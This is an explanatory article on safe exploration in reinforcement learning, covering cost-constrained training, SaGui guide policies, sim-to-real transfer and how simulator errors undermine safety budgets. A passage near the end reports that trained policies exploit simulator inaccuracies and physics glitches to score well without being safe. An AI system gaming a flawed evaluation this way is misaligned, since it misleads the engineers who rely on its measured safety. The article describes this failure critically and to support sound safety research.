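# Safe exploration with guide policies trained in imperfect simulators

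## Why an agent might learn caution in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe exploration studies how the machine can avoid wrecking itself or hurting somebody while it tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One way is to do the dangerous learning in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, where a crash damages nothing. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, learns caution there. Engineers then transfer it to the real machine as a *guide policy*, which protects a second policy, the *student*, while the student learns the machine's intended task. No simulator matches the world exactly, so the guide's caution may be wrong where the simulator is wrong.

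### A car, three tyres and a goal

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a spot behind three tyres without hitting them. The car receives a new command 60 times a second, but it responds with a delay, and the measurements of its position also arrive late.

The car's *state* is its situation at one instant, such as its position, heading and speed. An *action* is one command to the steering and the motor. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Most learning policies keep some randomness, because a car that always took the same action in a given state would never learn what the other actions do. An *episode* is one drive, from the start to the goal or to a time limit. After each action the car receives a *reward*, for instance the distance it just moved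 toward the goal, and it aims to maximize the total reward over the episode.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. At 60 commands a second, 100 steps is less than two seconds of driving. The discounted sum of rewards is the *return*.

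Nobody tells the car which commands are good, so it has to find out by trying things whose effects it cannot predict, such as turning hard at full speed next to a tyre. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid disaster. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it were promising. Exploring this way loses some score at worst in an Atari game, but it can fly a robot helicopter into the ground. They thought that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a long stretch, could do even more harm than random actions.

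### Costs and a budget

The simplest remedy would be to take points off for each tyre the car touches, but somebody has to decide how many. If the penalty is too small, the car will clip tyres to take a faster line, and if it is too large, the car will learn to stay at the start. A widespread alternative is to record unsafe events separately from the reward. Each step carries a *cost*, a number that is often 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The *cost return* is the expected sum of costs over an episode, with later costs discounted in some methods. The *cost budget*, $d$, is the highest cost return that still counts as safe.

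The standard model with both sets of books is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the car got there.) Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, who developed a guide method under the name SaGui, write it as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, r, c, d, \gamma \rangle$. The first two entries are the sets of possible states and actions, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. The remaining letters stand for the reward, cost, budget and discount factor. The agent's problem is then

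$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d.$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over randomness in the starting state, the policy's actions, and the state transitions. The agent does not initially know $\mathcal{P}$, $r$ or $c$.

Engineers can often write the reward, the cost and the budget $d$ into a simulator unchanged, but they can only approximate the transition function $\mathcal{P}$. The same policy will generally have different cost returns under two versions of $\mathcal{P}$, so it may stay under $d$ with one version and exceed it with the other.

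### What an average lets through

The constraint limits average cost, so it permits some unsafe steps within an episode and some bad episodes among many good ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no unsafe steps in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

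Trained policies do behave like this. Tetteh and Fleming tested several on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks, with a cost budget of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the task PointGoal1, a robot drives to goals among hazards. Policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, a well-known CMDP algorithm, averaged a cost of 19, within the budget, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. They also had not learned the task very well, with a return of 2.9, against about 25 for three other methods that exceeded the budget roughly twofold. Each method had only three training runs, but no policy in the comparison kept its worst tenth of episodes within the budget on any of three navigation tasks.

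Discounting loosens the limit further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the cost return. Tetteh and Fleming therefore score policies on undiscounted totals, even though the algorithms train on discounted ones.

Forbidding all violations is a different and harder problem than limiting their average number. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, the strictest of which require the cost to stay under a limit at every step with probability 1. A chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state, falls between the two. Limiting the average also limits this probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. For example, a policy that averages 0.01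 unsafe steps per episode, without discounting, has at least a 99% chance of completing an episode without one.

A low chance of trouble does not guarantee a low expected cost. If each step off the track counts as a cost of 1, a car that leaves the track in one episode out of 100 but then spends 200 steps off it has a 1 per cent chance of trouble and an expected cost of 2. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended their training algorithm to chance constraints because many safety requirements in robotics naturally take that form, such as a cap on the probability of a collision.

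Which version is right depends on the harm. A few brushes with a rubber tyre may be acceptable if they let a car learn fast, but a helicopter that has crashed once has no further episodes to average over. Yang et al. and Wendl et al. both use the expected-cost version, so a guide they call "safe" keeps its cost return within $d$ but may still touch a tyre occasionally.

### The safety weight

Most algorithms for CMDPs that people use in practice fold the cost back into the reward after all, but with a weight that adjusts itself during training. Write $J_R$ for the return and $J_C$ for the cost return. The *Lagrangian* is

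$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),\qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, works as a safety weight. The algorithm changes the policy so as to raise $L$, and more slowly changes $\lambda$ so as to lower it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic update, with a small step size $\eta$:

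$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr).$$

Suppose the budget is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the car's cost return is 60. The multiplier rises by 0.35 at the next update and keeps rising while the car is over budget, so hitting tyres becomes steadily less worthwhile. Once the cost return drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1 at each update and the car can drive a little faster. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier, fairly accurately, as "a learned price of constraint violation".

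Yang and colleagues write the weight as $\beta$ and train it by minimising $\beta\,(d - Q^c)$, where $Q^c$ comes from a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of the future cost of taking an action in a state. If the critic's estimate is above $d$, the bracket is negative and a larger $\beta$ makes the loss smaller, so training increases $\beta$.

In theory, there is a perfect weight that would let an algorithm treat the constrained problem as an ordinary one, but it is hard to find. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. A policy breaks the limit if the weight is too low and earns little return if it is too high. Updating the weight automatically does not reliably solve this problem. On PointGoal1, with a cost budget of 10, the basic update finished training with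 a return of 6.6 and a cost of about 9. Another update, modeled on the PID controllers used in industrial engineering, reached a return of 22, but its cost was 27, nearly three times the budget.

### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

The algorithm raises the safety weight only after the agent has acted unsafely. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real car the tyres take the impacts that the algorithm uses to set the weight.

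Caution learned through a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on safety costs, also tends to arrive late. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to oscillation and overshoot in the multiplier. The basic update adds up past violations of the cost limit, so the multiplier keeps rising until the policy is back within the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious, the multiplier falls, and the policy takes more risks again. Each swing can bring another period of violations. Their PID update damps the swings by also responding to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. It doesn't prevent the first collisions, which happen before the algorithm has any costs to respond to.

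Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a whole family of CMDP algorithms ensures safety only at convergence and may violate the constraint before that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same about SAC-Lagrangian, which they use to train their guide. Safe exploration allows a learner to perform badly while it learns, but requires it to be safe in every episode, including the first. Formally, $J_C(\pi_n) \le d$ must hold for every $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy that runs in episode $n$.

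An agent with no prior knowledge has no guarantee that even its first drive will be safe because, as Vignola and colleagues note, nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the system behaves. Some newer algorithms do maintain the safety constraint throughout training. The one by Mestres and colleagues keeps the violation below a bound at every update, with high probability, and the bound shrinks as the algorithm gathers more trial runs per update and its estimates become less biased. But this holds from the outset only if the initial policy is already safe, and that policy has to be obtained some other way.

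### The proposal of 2016

Amodei and colleagues had sketched an answer ten years earlier. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can hard-code a few such prohibitions. For example, they can program a helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this approach would work for an agent running a power grid, where there are too many possible failures to list.

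"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes "simulated exploration" as one way to make exploration safer. The agent would explore as much as possible in a simulator, learn about danger there, and then follow a more conservative exploration policy in the real world. Some real exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture complex situations perfectly. The paper also raises the question of how to update a policy safely from simulated experience that imperfectly represents the consequences of its actions, which is still the central research problem for this approach.

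This suggestion took up one paragraph, with no algorithm or experiment. The suggestion in a nearby paragraph, on "trusted policy oversight", was to restrict exploration to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull it out. The guide policy combines the two suggestions by using the simulator to produce the trusted policy.

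### Deploying, fine-tuning and guiding

A policy trained in a simulator can run on the real machine without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Mestres and colleagues did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, and *SPiDR* (2025) reports that two real robots with policies transferred this way stayed within their safety constraints. Because the policy doesn't explore in the real world, it causes no exploratory accidents there. However, it must learn the whole task in simulation and cannot improve afterwards.

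Fine-tuning continues training the simulator's policy on the real machine. Wendl and colleagues think practitioners would typically do this with an ordinary CMDP algorithm. The policy can then improve, but every update also changes the behaviour that made it safe, and ordinary CMDP algorithms don't guarantee safety during training. In simulated experiments by Yang and colleagues, starting from a safe pre-trained policy did not improve safety once training on the new task began.

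In the SaGui method, the guide policy stays fixed and available while a separate student learns the task. The *behaviour policy*, often a mixture of guide and student, chooses the actions the machine takes. A student whose own choices would send the car into the tyres does no damage as long as the guide takes over in time. The budget $d$ applies to the behaviour policy, so the student's own policy can remain unsafe for a long time. Safety therefore depends heavily on the guide, which behaved well under the simulator's $\mathcal{P}$ and now has to drive under the car's.

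## Training a guide before the task is known

A policy that leaves the car parked at the start will never touch a tyre, so it satisfies any cost budget, but a student can learn almost nothing from the data it collects. A useful guide has to move around. In the SaGui method, it has to learn to do so before anyone has chosen the goal, because the simulator supplies costs but no task reward. Researchers call this *reward-free* learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must do dozens of manipulation jobs, each with its own reward, without exploring its surroundings afresh for each one. Reward-free methods seldom include safety constraints. Yang and colleagues knew of only a few that did, all for problems with a small table of states or a linear structure.

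### Random actions cover little ground

A common way to make a policy explore is to reward it for being random. The *entropy* of a policy in a state, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(s))$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action. With eight actions to choose from, it peaks at $\log 8$, about 2.1, when all eight are equally likely. Adding entropy to the reward, with a weight $\alpha$, changes the agent's objective to

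$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\bigl(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(s_t))\bigr)\right],$$

with the cost return still limited to $d$. Yang and colleagues first set $r_t$ to zero everywhere, so that the policy becomes as random as the cost budget allows. They call this guide MaxEnt.

Random actions tend to cancel out, so a policy can have high entropy and still see very little of the map, particularly when states and actions are continuous. A walker who takes 1,000 equal steps in random directions typically ends up only about 32 step lengths from the start, because distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A car that picks forward or reverse at random 60 times a second will mostly shake in place. Random actions may also be unsafe, since one taken next to a hazard can easily lead into it. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*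 (2024) found that maximising the entropy of actions was a poor practice for cooperating agents under strict safety limits, and recommends rewarding novel observations instead.

### A reward for distance

SaGui's remedy is to pay the guide for moving. The auxiliary reward is the expected distance between the current state and the next one:

$$r^{\delta}_t=\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{P}(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\bigl[\delta\bigl(f(s_t),f(s_{t+1})\bigr)\bigr].$$

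The function $f$ keeps the part of the state in which movement counts, such as the position, and $\delta$ is any metric, meaning that it is zero only between identical points, equal in both directions, and never greater than the total distance through a third point. In the experiments, the reward is the distance the robot moved in one step. Yang, Simão and colleagues call it the "distance bonus" in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper on the method. The guide maximises this bonus plus the weighted entropy, within the cost budget.

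This reward is a crude measure of exploration. It doesn't depend on where the robot has already been, so driving in a small circle earns as much as driving across the map at the same speed. Yang and colleagues introduce the reward as a way to encourage the robot to visit new states but concede that it "does not explicitly promote exploration". They report that the robot explores much better in practice when it combines longer steps with high entropy, presumably because the randomness keeps it from settling into a circle.

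### Two critics and two weights

The algorithm that trains the guide, SAC-Lagrangian, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy together with a *critic*, a learned estimate of future reward. The Lagrangian version has two critics. The reward critic $Q^r$ estimates how much distance and entropy the guide will collect from a given state and action onwards, and the safety critic $Q^c$ does the same for cost. Each learns by comparing its estimate at one step with what happened at that step plus its own discounted estimate at the next. The safety critic, for instance, minimises

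$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\Bigl(Q^c(s_t,a_t)-\bigl(c_t+\gamma\,Q^c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

Training then shifts the policy towards actions that score well on

$$Q^r(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\,Q^c(s,a).$$

Suppose the robot can cut through a hazard, with an estimated future reward of 10 and a future cost of 4, or go around it, with a reward of 8 and no cost. Ignoring the entropy term, going around scores 8 whatever the safety weight $\beta$ is. Cutting through scores 9.2 when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 6 when $\beta$ is 1. The two routes tie at $\beta = 0.5$.

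Besides the safety weight $\beta$, SAC-Lagrangian can adapt $\alpha$, raising it whenever the policy's randomness falls below a chosen minimum. Yang and colleagues adapt both weights for the student, which may need to act fairly predictably to do its task well. For the guide, they adapt only $\beta$ and keep $\alpha$ fixed, so that the guide is always rewarded for randomness.

At each training step, the guide draws an action from its policy, and the simulator returns the next state and the cost. The program calculates the distance moved and stores the state, action, distance, cost and next state in a *replay buffer*, a memory that holds up to a million steps. After some number of steps, the program draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the reward critic, the safety critic, the policy and $\beta$. Then the cycle repeats. The evaluation of SaGui excludes this training, including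 the crashes.

The update of $\beta$ averages the predicted cost return over states from the whole buffer, not only over starting positions. This matters because a guide may have to take over in the middle of an episode, when the robot is already in a hazard. Yang and colleagues argue that training this way can "basically ensure" a cost return within $d$ even from there. That seems optimistic, because the average can be within $d$ while some states have predicted cost returns far above it. The buffer also contains only states that some version of the guide has visited, and a student with a different destination may reach others.

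### Guides with and without the distance reward

Yang and colleagues compared MaxEnt with the full SaGui guide on three maps in Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot drives to goals past hazards and fragile vases. The robot has only lidar readings, which give the positions of other objects relative to itself, and does not observe its own position.

| Map | Robot and obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost budget |
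|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point robot, one hazard | No object moves | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car, four hazards, four vases | The goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point robot, eight hazards, one vase | Everything | 25 |

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to its cost. MaxEnt was safe but stayed in a small area. The guide with the distance reward covered a visibly larger area on the static and semi-dynamic maps, and videos show the same contrast on the dynamic map. The evidence consists of plotted trajectories, with no measurement of the area covered, so it is hard to say how much larger it was.

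Students were also trained under each guide on the static map, with ten runs per method. Data collection was safe with both guides, but the students with the wider-ranging guide needed fewer interactions to find good policies. So the distance reward made learning faster but not safer, at least on the easiest map, where MaxEnt was already safe enough.

### What one guide can serve

Because the guide is trained without a task reward, engineers can train it once and use it for many students. A robot that has to visit a different place each day needs a new student for each destination, but it can keep the same guide because the hazards don't change. If the guide is reused for enough tasks, the simulated training it required becomes negligible per task.

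The drawback is that the guide has no input for the goal. In the Safety Gym experiments, the state on the real task consists of lidar readings of the hazards and of the goal, and the program deletes the goal readings before it passes the state to the guide. The guide can steer around the hazards but will drive straight past the goal. It can keep a student safe and supply varied data, but it cannot demonstrate the task, so SaGui trains a separate student rather than adapting the guide.

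The costs, unlike the rewards, have to be the same in every task. A guide trained to avoid hazards and vases has not learned to avoid pedestrians. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their proof that a safe guide stays safe after the transfer assumes that the simulator reproduces future costs exactly.

### Spreading the guide's time more evenly

A better exploration reward might look at where the guide spends its time. The *occupancy* of a state is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends there:

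$$\rho_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s).$$

Yang and colleagues left this approach to future work. It avoids a failure of methods that reward novelty, which Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues describe in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026). Once the robot has explored a room, the room is no longer novel, so the policy shifts to places that still earn a reward. By the end of training, the robot may have discovered many states while its final policy keeps to a small region. Such a policy would be a poor guide, since the engineers transfer only the final policy. In the simplest case, with a finite number of states, the method of Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues minimises $\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)^2$. This sum is 1 for a policy that stays in one state and $1/N$ for a policy that divides its time evenly among $N$ states.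 The method has no safety constraint.

In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) include a cost limit. They maximise the entropy of the occupancy over states and actions, minus a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit. They call several earlier methods, including one by Yang and Spaan, heuristic because nobody had proved that they converge. Another earlier method had a proof, but it covered only the average over all the policies produced during training, so a policy that exceeded the limit in one round could be offset by one well below it in another. Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy comes close to the highest entropy possible within the limit, and exceeds the limit by no more than a small chosen amount. A guide is a single policy, so it needs this kind of guarantee, although the proof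 covers only finite problems.

### Exploring with a policy that fails

All of this concerns coverage in the simulator, and the same policy may visit different states on the real machine. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that a policy that cannot do the task on the real machine can still be useful there, because gathering useful data about a task takes much less precision than solving it often does. An arm that cannot push a puck to its target may still hit the puck, and every hit shows something about how the puck slides.

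Their theory compares a simulator and a real system with the same states, actions, rewards and starting state. Only the transition probabilities differ. For any state and action, the probability of any outcome differs between the two by at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$, a number the learner need not know. An episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Three further assumptions make the mathematics tractable:

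- The transition probabilities in both systems have a simple structure, which $m$ numerical features of each state and action can describe. The learner has the simulator's features but not the real system's.
- In the simulator, some policy can reach every direction in the space of features.
- The functions that the learner uses to predict future reward are rich enough to stay accurate as it works backwards through an episode.

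The usual practice is to transfer the simulator's best policy to the real system. A standard result, the simulation lemma, shows that this policy's loss there, relative to the best possible policy, is at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. With $H = 100$ steps and an error of $\epsilon_{\text{sim}} = 0.001$, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 100. With an error of 0.01, the bound is 200, which exceeds the maximum possible loss and so guarantees nothing.

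The learner needs real data to do much better than the simulator's error allows, and the usual ways of collecting it can be extremely slow. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct problems in which a learner that has no simulator and follows its current best policy with occasional random actions needs a number of episodes that grows as $2^{H/2}$. Starting from the simulator's best policy and adding random actions can take $2^H$ episodes.

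### The combination lock

Both results are based on a problem that resembles a combination lock. The agent starts in a corridor. At each step, one action keeps it there, and the other gives a small reward but drops it into a pit for the rest of the episode. An agent still in the corridor at the last step has a chance of a larger reward. In one version, the final transition succeeds with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality, and the two are otherwise identical.

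Taking the small reward at once is best in the simulator, so the transferred policy always drops. If one action in five is random, the agent stays in the corridor with probability 1/10 at each step and gets through ten steps about once in ten billion episodes, so it will almost never learn that the prize is worth waiting for. A policy trained in the simulator to reach the end of the corridor gets there on its first real attempt.

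For each step $h$, the proposed algorithm trains a set of policies in the simulator that together reach every feature direction at that step. For half of the $T$ episodes on the real system, it picks one of these policies, follows it up to step $h$, and then acts completely at random until the episode ends. It fits a prediction of future reward to this data by least squares, working backwards from the last step, and derives a policy from the prediction. It uses the remaining episodes to test this policy against the simulator's best policy, and keeps the better one.

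Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the result is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\le\frac{\lambda}{64\,m\,H A^3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\ge C\cdot\frac{m^2H^{16}}{\epsilon^8}\log\frac{H|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, $\lambda$ measures how easily policies can reach the hardest feature direction in the simulator, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate prediction functions, and $C$ is a constant. The amount of real data needed is now polynomial in $H$ rather than exponential. The first condition does not involve $\epsilon$, so a simulator that meets it is good enough for any accuracy, given enough real data.

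These numbers are not practical advice. Even ignoring all other factors, $2^H$ does not exceed $H^{16}$ until episodes are about 109 steps long. In the proof's version of the lock, the first condition becomes $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\le 1/(8192H)$, which for ten steps means an error below about one in 82,000. But the version with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 has an error of 1/2, and the algorithm still solved it quickly in a computer experiment. The condition is sufficient, but whether it is necessary is an open question.

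The proof fails without the random actions at the end of each exploratory episode. Suppose three actions have exactly the same effect in the simulator. A policy can cover all the simulator's features by trying only one of them, and if another is the best action in reality, no amount of data from that policy will reveal it. The simulator's policies can still bring the agent close enough to the states that matter for a short burst of random actions to find what those policies miss.

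### Chopsticks, a hammer and a puck

For the robot experiments, Wagenmaker and colleagues replaced the theoretical algorithm with a simpler one. They train 10 to 20 exploration policies together with a classifier that predicts from the robot's state which policy is in control. A policy gets a bonus when the classifier identifies it correctly, which pushes the policies towards different behaviour. The policies then collect data on the target system, and SAC learns the task from that data.

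Two of the tests used an altered simulator in place of the real world. In the first, a robot arm had to touch a hanging ball with a pair of chopsticks, and earned a reward only on contact. When the simulator's best policy collected the data, the arm never touched the ball and SAC learned nothing. SAC learned the task with exploration policies, although most of them never earned any reward and a first round of trials was needed to find the few that did. In the second test, an arm hammered in a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the range covered in training. SAC learned something from the simulator's best policy in this test, but more slowly and with a much lower final success rate than with exploration policies.

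The third test used a real Franka arm, which had to push a 75 mm wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies from the simulator failed at first, even after training with randomised friction. Fine-tuning the simulator's best policy with SAC still failed in all six runs, while learning from the data of 15 exploration policies succeeded in all six. The difference is striking for one task, but plain SAC may be a weak baseline. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAC lost performance on transfer, and looks for ways to prevent this without more complicated algorithms.

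These exploration policies had an advantage over a SaGui guide because their training included the task reward as well as the bonus for being different. In the chopsticks test, policies trained for diversity alone did substantially worse. This suggests that training without the task reward slows learning, at least when the reward is as hard to find as a small ball in mid-air.

### No cost in the theory

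The work of Wagenmaker and colleagues does not limit harm during exploration. Their model has rewards but no costs or budget, and their theoretical algorithm takes the real system to unusual states and then acts at random. The closest thing to a safety rule in the puck experiment is a one-point deduction when the puck leaves the table. The same procedure would be a bad way to drive a car among tyres, and a worse way to fly a helicopter.

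A cost budget would cause at least two problems for the proof. Some feature directions may be reachable only by policies that exceed the budget, and then no safe set of policies would cover them all. The proof also needs the random actions at the end of an episode, which would have to stop near anything dangerous. The intuition behind the theory may not carry over to safety either. A robot arm that misjudges a puck's position by a centimetre still collects useful data, but a car that makes the same error with a tyre may hit it.

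## How simulators differ from the world and what this does to safety

A simulator can be wrong about how a robot moves, what its sensors measure, who or what else is nearby, and which outcomes count as harm. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well one policy does in each. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. For example, a car that steers by lidar will drive just as well if every tyre in the simulator is the wrong colour. For a guide policy, the performance gap that matters most is in the cost return, and it is dangerous when the cost is higher in the real environment than in simulation.

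### What simulators get wrong

The simplest errors are wrong values. A simulator needs a value for every mass, friction coefficient and motor gain, but some of these are hard to measure and some change with wear. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the car will learn to brake too late. Engineers can correct such values by *system identification*, which means adjusting them until the simulator reproduces recordings of the real machine. But the recordings have to include events that are affected by the values in question. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that grasps that never slip reveal little about sliding friction, and that different combinations of motor strength, payload and gain can produce nearly identical motion. By the same logic, recordings of careful driving provide little information about how the car skids.

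Tuning a simulator's parameters cannot make up for a physical effect it doesn't model. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot handled a cardboard object that the simulator treated as rigid. Real cardboard dents at the surface and its edges round off, which reduced the effective friction and made unexpected slipping the most common failure. Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded force at once, but a real motor lags, has play in its gears and weakens as the battery voltage drops. A car moving at 4 metres a second covers 40 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that leaves out a delay of that length puts the last safe braking point 40 centimetres too close to an obstacle.

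A simulator's calculations can even produce physically impossible events. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in one time step while the robot was not touching it. Such "explosions" are a known fault of programs that calculate contact between rigid objects.

Simulated sensors are usually too clean. Real depth cameras lose readings on shiny surfaces, and their errors vary with distance and motion and persist from one reading to the next. Many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size. A policy can average out that kind of noise over a few readings, but if a shiny post is missing from one real reading, it will probably be missing from the next too.

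A simulator can't register a safety violation for a hazard it leaves out, such as a cable across the floor. Simulators often include people but oversimplify them. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) used a simulator to study collisions in which a driver follows another car that brakes. A pilot run with the default driver model produced no contacts because that model keeps very large gaps. The researchers had to simulate a range of drivers, from timid to aggressive, to get the short gaps that occur on real roads. A guide trained among the default drivers might learn that it can brake hard in front of anyone.

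The cost signal may also be a poor measure of harm. A simulator can supply exact information about every collision, whereas a real robot often cannot detect collisions, and programmers may be tempted to score whatever is easy to check. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on. Their test program scored runs largely by the car's final heading. The combination of settings with the highest score, 54 per cent success, never produced a complete turn under the controller. The car typically stopped at 158 degrees, and reached 180 only by coasting after the controller had handed back control. The test program also rejected 73 acceptable runs because collision alarms went off while the simulator was resetting the scene.

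### A budget that holds only in simulation

Small errors in the physics can make a large difference to safety. Suppose a walking robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping at each step in the simulator and a 0.3 per cent chance on the real floor. An episode lasts 200 steps, each slip costs 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.5. The expected costs are

$$200\times 0.001=0.2\ \text{ in the simulator}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 200\times 0.003=0.6\ \text{ in reality.}$$

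The robot stays well within the budget in the simulator but exceeds it on the real floor, although the slip probabilities per step differ by only 0.002. The chance of at least one slip in an episode rises from 18 to 45 per cent.

A short trial on the real floor might not reveal the problem. In five episodes, or 1,000 steps, the robot will slip three times on average, but it has about a one-in-five chance of slipping no more than once, which would fit the simulator's prediction.

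The calculation is probably too optimistic because it treats slips as independent. A robot that has just slipped is off balance, perhaps in a posture it never encountered in training, so one slip can lead to another. *Physical AI* describes this as a general problem in which an early mistake takes the robot into unfamiliar states, where its next action is worse.

Training across many simulators with different parameters, known as domain randomisation, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a policy slips 0.2 times per episode on half the simulated floors and 0.6 times on the other half, it averages 0.4 and meets the budget, but it will still exceed the budget on a slippery floor. *SPiDR* gives this kind of averaging as one reason simulated costs can be too low, and reports that a real race car and a real quadruped exceeded their limits after ordinary domain randomisation.

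A single simulator can overestimate one danger and underestimate another. Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their simulated J-turns with two turns by a real Mini Cooper. The changes in heading matched closely, but the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's. The real car's body rolled 8 to 11 times as far as the simulated car's, even though the real car was moving more slowly. The likely cause is that the simulated suspension is much too stiff. With this simulator, a cost based on sideways acceleration could make a guide too cautious, and a cost based on roll could fail to teach it to avoid tipping over.

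### Training favours the simulator's mistakes

A simulator's overestimates and underestimates of danger tend not to cancel out, because training steers the policy toward the underestimates. The policy avoids places where the simulator exaggerates a danger, which at worst means taking a longer route. But where the simulator misses a danger, the policy can collect more reward without penalty in simulation, so training sends it there more and more often. A simulator that is right on average can therefore produce a policy that is much more dangerous than it appears in simulation.

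Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score very well in simulation only because of such inaccuracies. *Physical AI* lists several found in physics engines: objects that sink into each other, sudden impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. A guide rewarded for distance, as SaGui's is, would score very well if a glitch like the one that launched the can threw the robot across the room. An easy precaution is to rerun the trained policy with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings, and to discard any behaviour that stops working.

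The problem can be much worse when the simulator is itself a neural network trained on recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined such simulators for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simulators were accurate on recordings they had not seen in training. Policies trained in them fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when physics, rather than the network, determined what happened next.

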